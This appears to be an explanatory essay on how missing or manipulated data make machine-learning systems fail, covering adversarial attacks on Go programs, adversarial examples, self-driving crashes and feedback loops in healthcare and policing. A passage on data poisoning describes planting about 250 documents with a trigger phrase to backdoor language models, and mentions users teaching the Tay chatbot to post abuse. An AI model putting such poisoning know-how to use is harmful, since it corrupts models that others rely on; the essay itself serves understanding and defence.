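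The forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* quotes an explanation from KataGo's developer, David Wu. The network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like walking along it in every direction and adding up the liberties. A ring has no end, so the walk counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 5 liberties and the enemy group around it has 7. The ring will normally lose a race to capture, but a network that goes round twice counts 10 liberties and predicts that the ring will win. Wu estimates that such a rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training hardly ever penalises it. His explanation is a conjecture about what the network computes, but it fits the sudden reversals in KataGo's estimates.

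Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and human players have used the same strategy against several other programs. An opponent could therefore practise on a public system and then attack a private one.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the trick.

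Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. For the second repair, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained a new adversary against each repair. The table gives results at 65,536 visits per move.

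| Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The first repair had looked more effective a few months earlier. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, reports that an adversary won only 27% of games at this level of search against the December 2023 version. Wu added the adversary's positions to the training data, but the researchers still found an adversary that won more than half its games against the next version.

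KataGo also has a weakness that has nothing to do with rings. An adversary trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo won 91% of games against it at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that at that moment. The shape is usually harmless and the rule rarely matters, but together they decide the game. Deeper search protects KataGo better against this trick than against the ring.

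It is as hard here as it was with shortcuts to tell whether the fault lies in the data or the learner. The transformer was meant to test whether convolutional networks are vulnerable because they count locally and so lose track of a ring. It lost too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only itself seldom sees positions it would not create. Each repair worked against the attack it was trained on, which also suggests that data was missing. But human players who have understood one ring can handle the variants with little extra effort, whereas the repaired networks had to learn them more or less one at a time. The gap came from the data, but it was hard to fill because the networks generalised poorly.

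Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers cut the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games, and the earlier repairs also held up well against attacks that did not adapt.

In August 2026 the KataGo project switched its training games to transformer networks, which are stronger than all its earlier networks. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. The 2024 transformer was weaker and trained for much less time, so its defeat is only modest evidence that the new ones are vulnerable.

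### The Marines and the cardboard box

Finding KataGo's weakness took a great deal of computation, but some Marines apparently defeated a person detector built for the US military in an afternoon. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The detector was part of Squad X, a programme of the military research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Business Insider reports that engineers spent six days improving the system while a team of Marines walked about in front of it. The Marines then devised a game to test it. Eight of them put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it undetected.

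All eight marines fooled the robot. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* describes how five of them did it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one held branches and posed as a tree.

These news stories all retell Scharre's book, so together they count as one source, and DARPA does not seem to have published a report on the test. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the detector worked, how often it caught people who walked normally, or whether anyone repeated the exercise. The somersaults are better evidence of a gap in the data than the box or the camouflage, because the whole body was in view and only the movement was new. A box hides a person from any detector that relies on shape, and camouflage fools people too.

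The story is still plausible, and it fits the two conditions well. The Marines had spent days watching what the detector reacted to, which helped them guess what it would miss, and they could produce the missing cases with their own bodies.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to see. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention researchers who added noise to normal X-rays until a classifier labelled them abnormal. Small changes can do this because a picture contains thousands of pixel values, so small effects can add up. If changing each of 3,000 values shifts a class's score by 0.005, the total shift is 15, enough to overturn almost any decision.

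In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of the errors attackers can induce in models come from the data. Many researchers had for some years regarded these errors as quirks of the models. Pictures contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that correlate with the labels, both in the training data and in new pictures. Using these patterns makes a model more accurate, so training for accuracy favours them, and an attacker can alter them without changing what a person sees.

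Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, the collection of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and chose a new class at random for each one.
2. They altered each picture slightly until a trained model assigned it to the new class. A picture of a dog might now count as "ship" for the model while still looking like a dog.
3. They labelled every picture with its new class, so that to a human eye the labels were nonsense.
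4. They trained a fresh model on this collection and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The fresh model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The labels had no connection with what the pictures visibly showed, so the model can only have learned from the faint patterns, which turned out to identify real dogs and ships. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class on the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, but the model was still right 43.7% of the time.

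A visible example works in much the same way. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* mentions an experiment in which an object-recognition program mistook an apple for an iPod because the apple had a paper label with the word "iPod" on it. The program was CLIP, whose varied training data had made it much more reliable on sketches and images of cluttered kitchens. On the web, the text in a picture is a very good predictor of its caption. CLIP's data accurately reflected the web, but anyone can exploit what it learned from them by writing a misleading label.

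The experiment proves that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns, but not that all do. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no such patterns, as shown by the fact that a model trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. These examples do look like plain faults of the model.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) that some weakness would remain even with perfect data. They trained networks on an artificial task, telling points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger one in 500 dimensions. They could draw as many training points as they wanted from the true distribution, so the data were not skewed, partial or old. One network made no mistakes on millions of random test points, yet they could find misclassified points close to ordinary ones.

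Geometry explains why. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, if a model errs on a share $\mu$ of the points, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{z_\mu}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_\mu$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of one in a million, $z_\mu$ is 4.75, and with $n = 500$ the distance is about 0.21. Two points chosen at random are typically 1.4 apart. A one-in-a-million error is thus a short step away from nearly everywhere, provided that somebody is looking for it.

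Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them. People seem to recognise dogs without being nearly as open to manipulation, so the geometry cannot make this weakness inevitable for every task. But the objection does refute the idea that flawless sampling would be enough, because a model with any errors at all may be safe when inputs arise by chance and still be unsafe against an opponent who looks for those errors.

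### Poisoned training data

An opponent can also tamper with the examples a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. When malicious records made up 8% of the data, the recommended dose changed by 75% for half the patients. Siva Kumar and colleagues also list Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users taught it to post abuse.

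Language models learn from billions of web pages. Researchers often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of these pages to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data that were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

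About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, the attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents for the largest model.

A plausible reason is that the phrase occurred nowhere else, so the clean documents contained nothing to contradict the 250 poisoned ones. A held-out test would not expose the problem, because ordinary text does not contain the phrase. An attacker can exploit this kind of gap in the data by filling it before anyone else does.

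The finding has limits. Gibberish output is more a nuisance than a danger, today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and an attacker still has to get the documents past any filtering the developer does. Subtler behaviour might take more documents to implant or might not survive later training. But it no longer seems safe to assume that a training collection is too big to poison.

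### Data from war

All these difficulties occur together in armed conflict, where opponents have the strongest reasons to look for weak points. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that an autonomous military system needs data from its surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its makers used to develop and test it. Each of these qualities is hard to achieve in war.

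Such data are scarce because wars are, fortunately, uncommon, and each has its own terrain, weather and equipment. A camera that learned in the glare of an American desert test range may misread a headlight in fog, to take an example from Popular Science. The shortage has eased in one place. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of drone video since 2022. That is an enormous collection, and it comes from a single war. (Armies can add simulated data, which bring problems of their own.)

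The data also go out of date faster than in most civilian uses, because the enemy changes its behaviour on purpose. Soldiers who learn that drones recognise a certain vehicle will cover it, alter it or stop driving it, and they learn more about which inputs to avoid each time the system succeeds. Civilian data can go out of date too, as when shoppers changed their habits in 2020, but the shoppers were not trying to confuse a recommendation system.

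Finally, the enemy can deceive the sensors, a tactic engineers call spoofing. Holland Michel gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, reports that an area probably contains no civilians. Soldiers who act on the report have no sign that it is wrong and may have no time to check.

He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure they will happen but can't predict what they will be. If tests have shown that a targeting camera confuses trees with people, its operators can watch for that mistake. But if the camera mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a crowd, and no test included radiators, they have no reason to doubt it until after they have fired.

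UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and that this sets them apart from other weapons. "Unforeseeable" is a little too strong. Perhaps nobody predicted the somersaults, but anyone could have predicted that Marines would try to trick the system, and letting them try for an afternoon revealed more than watching them walk for six days. Tests against people who are free to cheat can reveal some unknown failures, but they cannot show that none are left, as the repairs to KataGo showed. An enemy will also have more time to look for failures than the Marines did.

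Some of the consequences for autonomous weapons are legal. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions against harming civilians, and a commander can do neither reliably without some idea of how the weapon will behave. A common proposal is to hold people responsible for whatever the weapon does, but Holland Michel asks how that could work for a failure that no existing test could have revealed. He also thinks it isn't enough to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking other machines, because a weapon with incomplete data about a building may still hit the people inside.

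A good score on a test range should probably count for less in this field than almost anywhere else, because it estimates performance only on the range's own distribution. In war, the opponent helps choose the distribution after seeing the weapon at work. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate would at least restrict the set $S$ of inputs that an enemy can present to it. Human approval of each strike also helps, but only if the human has a source of information other than the sensor that the enemy has fooled.

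## Accidents: how far data were the cause in automated driving

Self-driving cars combine learned components with rules that engineers wrote, and companies decide where the cars drive and who supervises them. A gap in the training data is therefore only one possible cause when such a car hurts somebody. Official investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents in enough detail to ask, for each one, whether changing only the training data would have prevented the harm.

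### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The system was driving at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

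| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
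| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Radar detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

NTSB's technical annex, *Vehicle Automation Report*, explains how the wrong labels led to wrong predictions. The system assigned most objects a goal based on their class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk, because its design did not account for people crossing elsewhere. It could still project the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

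The system also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg's positions, taken together, would have shown something moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane, but each time the label changed, the system started again with what it treated as a new object.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but another rule delayed its response. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so its engineers made the system wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take hard braking. This gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the collision was unavoidable after that second, the system would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

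A rough calculation shows what this cost. The car was moving at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police worked out that it could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

Brakes need a few tenths of a second to take full effect, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at about 15 to 20 mph instead of 39.

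The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British test centre that staged the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car avoided a collision or slowed down a lot.

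The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings.

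The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It did not list training data among the contributing factors, which included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### The argument that the data caused it

Somebody who still wants to blame the data could argue like this:

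1. The car hit Herzberg because its software failed to recognise her and predict where she was going.
2. The software had learned to recognise pedestrians from examples.
3. With enough examples of people pushing bicycles across roads at night, it would have recognised her.
4. If it had recognised her, it would have braked in time.
5. So the lack of such examples caused her death.

The first two premises are roughly right, although the assumption that nobody crosses away from a crosswalk was a design choice. The third is plausible but untested, because the NTSB examined how the software worked and not the data it was trained on. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles might well switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", as Uber's did. But the night-time tests by George and colleagues showed that more examples do not guarantee recognition.

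Uber had also probably recorded many cases of people crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely came across such pedestrians. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators for these encounters. It knew about the problem but had not designed the prediction software to deal with it.

The fourth premise is probably true, because a stable "pedestrian" label would have allowed the system to project her path. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But that version also kept the tracking history, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking, so the simulation can't show what better recognition alone would have achieved.

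Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if "caused" means "was necessary for her death". Many other things were causes in that sense. She would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road, or if Uber had left the Volvo's emergency braking on. A second operator might also have prevented her death. Accidents usually have several necessary causes, and none of the premises is a reason to single out this one.

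The crash would not have happened without the road either, so we need a way to choose between necessary causes. One sensible way is to ask which of them somebody could have foreseen and changed with reasonable effort, and which changes would prevent other accidents too. By that standard, the braking rules and the poorly supervised operator matter more as causes than the data. Adding pictures of people with bicycles would mainly prevent accidents like this one, while a working backup protects people even in situations that nobody thought to include in the examples.

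The best argument for blaming the data is that Uber was developing a car that would eventually have no operator. An attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, but the car would still have been just as bad at recognising people. This seems right about what Uber had to fix before it could remove the operator. It is less convincing as an explanation of her death, because Uber knew the software it was testing was unfinished, and safety depended on the backups.

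### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane, which ran over her and dragged her about 6 metres. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no operator or passengers on board. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate wrote that the accident would not have occurred without the human driver. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls this narrowly true but not the whole story. Like the argument that blames bad data for the Tempe accident, it singles out one cause and leaves out others.

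Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, reconstructed the events from the lawyers' report and a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and parts of the technical report are blacked out, so he advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

The woman stepped onto the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. A learned model correctly predicted that she would leave the robotaxi's lane in time, and the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way and a Nissan was heading for her. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but its software did not account for possible collisions between other road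 users.

The Nissan hit her about two seconds later. The robotaxi's software soon lost track of her, and then detected her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. According to Exponent, braking immediately at that point would have avoided the collision. The software sent the brake command about half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at nearly 19 mph.

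The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, after which the software would often pull over to clear the road. According to Exponent, quoted in The Autopian, the detector made this mistake because only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light, just before the impact. Cruise also acknowledged that a map error kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time. The robotaxi finally stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

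The first impact and the dragging should be considered separately. Different data might have helped with the first impact, for instance by teaching the software to keep track of people whom another car has just hit. But California law already requires drivers to take care around pedestrians in crosswalks and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep them safe. A robotaxi that had eased off instead of accelerating would have had more time to react, regardless of its training. This was not the only complaint about Cruise cars and pedestrians. When the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation, it noted that it had looked into two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

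More driving data would have been very little help with the dragging, because the situation is so rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 30 to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of recording even one example. Yet the risk was too large to ignore. If Cruise's 950 cars had each driven 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), they would have had roughly one such collision every two years at the low end of the estimate and five a year at the high end.

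Engineers don't need training examples to write a rule that a car must stay where it is after hitting what may be a person, until somebody has checked. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that the company was under pressure to keep stranded robotaxis from blocking streets, which had brought it a lot of bad publicity. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the remedy as an update to the collision detection software that would have kept the car where it was. The update may have involved some new training data, but letting the car move off by itself was a design choice.

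Designers can expect that people will sometimes end up under cars, even if they can't foresee details such as a woman being thrown off a Nissan. Some Cruise employees described the sequence of events as an "insane hypothetical" that nobody could have planned for, but they had a point only about the details.

### Glare, fog and dust

Sometimes the data are inadequate before they reach any learned component, because the sensor has recorded too little. NHTSA has been investigating this possibility in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the camera images are too poor and warn the driver.

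NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, after which it may seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

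Would better training data have prevented these crashes? They could not have restored a car that had vanished from the picture in the glare. Radar might have detected it, since radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and NHTSA seems interested in this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from July, asks for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but the agency has not published the document, and it would be unwise to guess what it contains. (Radar has weaknesses of its own. In Tempe it was radar that first took Herzberg for a vehicle.)

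Better data is more likely to help with the missing warnings. Detecting a blinded camera is one of the easier kinds of novelty detection, because engineers can collect examples of glare and fog in advance. Tesla began work on an update to its software for detecting this in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

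Even a timely warning only helps if the driver can take over. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions, or that they needed to act. As in Tempe, the design relied on a person to compensate for a weakness that the person could not easily see. The investigation was still open in July 2026, and nobody had established how much each of these factors mattered.

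### Robotaxi recalls

Recalls show weaknesses that have not yet caused serious harm. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update across the fleet. In May 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 1,212 cars because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. Missing data are a credible explanation, because a thin chain across a driveway takes up few points in a lidar scan and such chains are uncommon on public roads. The same month Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after one wrongly predicted what a car coming from the side would do and collided with it. A gap in the data could also explain that collision, although the planning software might have left more room for a wrong prediction.

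Failures to stop for school buses are harder to explain in this way. Drivers throughout the United States have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they sometimes drove past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo changed its software to fix the problem.

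In the Atlanta case that led NHTSA to investigate, the robotaxi stopped beside a school bus, so it had detected something in the way, but then drove around the front of the bus while children were getting off. It may have failed to recognise the lights and stop sign on the bus's side, which more examples could improve, or it may have recognised them and still proceeded. The recall does not establish which happened. The five later cases suggest that neither recognition nor decision-making was as simple to fix as the company had thought, and that a rule any learner driver can state in a sentence may be difficult to implement in a partly learned system.

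### Single cases and crash rates

None of these cases shows whether automated cars crash more or less often than people do. In the most careful comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted crashes by outcome, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police reports from the same areas, adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars mostly drove and for injuries not reported to the police.

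Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The fleet had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, and the company's own running count showed similar reductions.

These differences are large, and errors in the method are unlikely to explain all of them. Still, the researchers work for Waymo, and the correction for unreported injuries is an estimate. Serious crashes were so few that the 95% interval around the 85% runs from 39% to 99%. The cars drove in four mostly warm cities, and the comparison excluded motorways. It also provides no evidence about other companies. Crash rates for FSD, for example, reflect both the software and a driver who corrects it, so they can't be compared with Waymo's.

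A good average can hide a specific weakness, as with the obstacle detector at night. A fleet could injure 85% fewer people than human drivers do and still pass stopped school buses, because it drives only a tiny share of its miles near buses that are letting children off. The school bus problem should be fixed even if the low crash rate is a good reason to let the cars operate.

Deaths are harder still to compare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that it does better than this, a fleet without a single death would need

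$$\frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

and more if anybody died. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation at the RAND Corporation in 2016 and got 275 million miles, using the slightly lower death rate of the time.

The same arithmetic limits what the Tempe crash can show about Uber's death rate. Uber's test cars had driven about 3 million miles by March 2018. At the human rate, the chance of at least one death over that distance is about 3.5%, so a single death is grounds for suspicion. But the 95% confidence interval for Uber's true rate runs from 0.7 to about 150 times the human rate. The evidence that Uber's cars were dangerous comes mainly from investigators' findings about the braking rules, the discarded tracking history and the unmonitored operators.

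## Harmful effects of systems that work as trained

Some systems cause harm even though their outputs agree with their data, unlike the software in the Tempe crash, which never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. The harm occurs when someone acts on an accurate prediction and gets a result nobody wanted. For example, if crews repair streetlights based on past complaints, streets where few people complain can stay dark. Testing on held-out data cannot detect this kind of harm because the predictions are accurate on that data too.

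### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one method learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

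Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, that 6% of those with asthma die when they go to intensive care, and that 25% of those with asthma would die at home. (Only the first figure is close to the real data.) A model that predicts 6% for asthma is exactly right about past patients, and about held-out patients too, since they received the same care. But a hospital that sends these patients home because of the prediction raises their death rate to 25%. The model estimates the first of these probabilities, and the doctor needs the second:

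$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 6\%, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 25\%$$

The data say little about the second, because doctors had sent few such patients home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the project chose it because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed, such as one about pregnant women, who might also have received extra care.

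Caruana and his co-workers later trained a more flexible but still readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it too rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment. In a talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under usual care. It becomes dangerous when somebody uses it to decide what care patients should get.

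Intensive care may not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, as had 34.4% of those without asthma. These are raw rates for a small group with a different illness, and the patients with and without asthma may have differed in age or general health. Still, the rates suggest that an expert who changes the asthma weight by hand is partly guessing how large it should be.

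### Cost of care as a proxy for need

The pneumonia project predicted death, the outcome its designers cared about. Designers often have no record of the quantity that matters, so they train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that takes its place. Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

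The software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost \$5,147 for Black patients and \$4,995 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, a Black patient's care cost \$1,801 less per year than a white patient's. The possible reasons Obermeyer and his co-authors mention include distrust of the health system, doctors' biases, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments. Leaving race out of the software's inputs did not help, because a model that predicts cost correctly will still rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick white patient.

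The researchers then trained three models on the same inputs, changing only the label. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
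| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those the model ranked as highest-risk, and made it only somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. An experimental label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

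The study's best-known finding is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The retrained model raised the share to only 26.7%, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, since people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, but blood pressure readings and blood tests showed the same bias.

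Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Patrols that create the records

The hospital's records existed before anyone used the software on them, but in a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data later used to train it or its successor.

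Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records show 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day, software predicts a crime in whichever district has more recorded crimes, and the police patrol that district, find one crime and record it. After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 92%, although actual crime was equal throughout. A test on the new records would still give the software a perfect score, because the patrol found a crime every day in the district the software had predicted.

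Real departments do not send every patrol to one place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a milder rule that assigns each patrol at random, with probabilities proportional to the records. This is equivalent to a classic urn problem in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. When crime rates are equal, the first district's share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. More patrols bring the share closer to that value, not to an even split. With starting counts of 11 and 10, the share has a 95% chance of settling between about 32% and 73%.

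If patrols find crime at different rates in two districts, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of patrols that find a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other. With rates that close, the process is very slow. If both districts started with the same number of records, the safer district's records would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold before the other district had 90% of the total. The process is much faster when old records expire, as in PredPol, a commercial program that used only recent data. In a simulation of two Oakland neighbourhoods in which 1% of records expired each day, virtually all patrols went to one neighbourhood within 1,000 days, although estimates of drug use there justified sending 56.7%.

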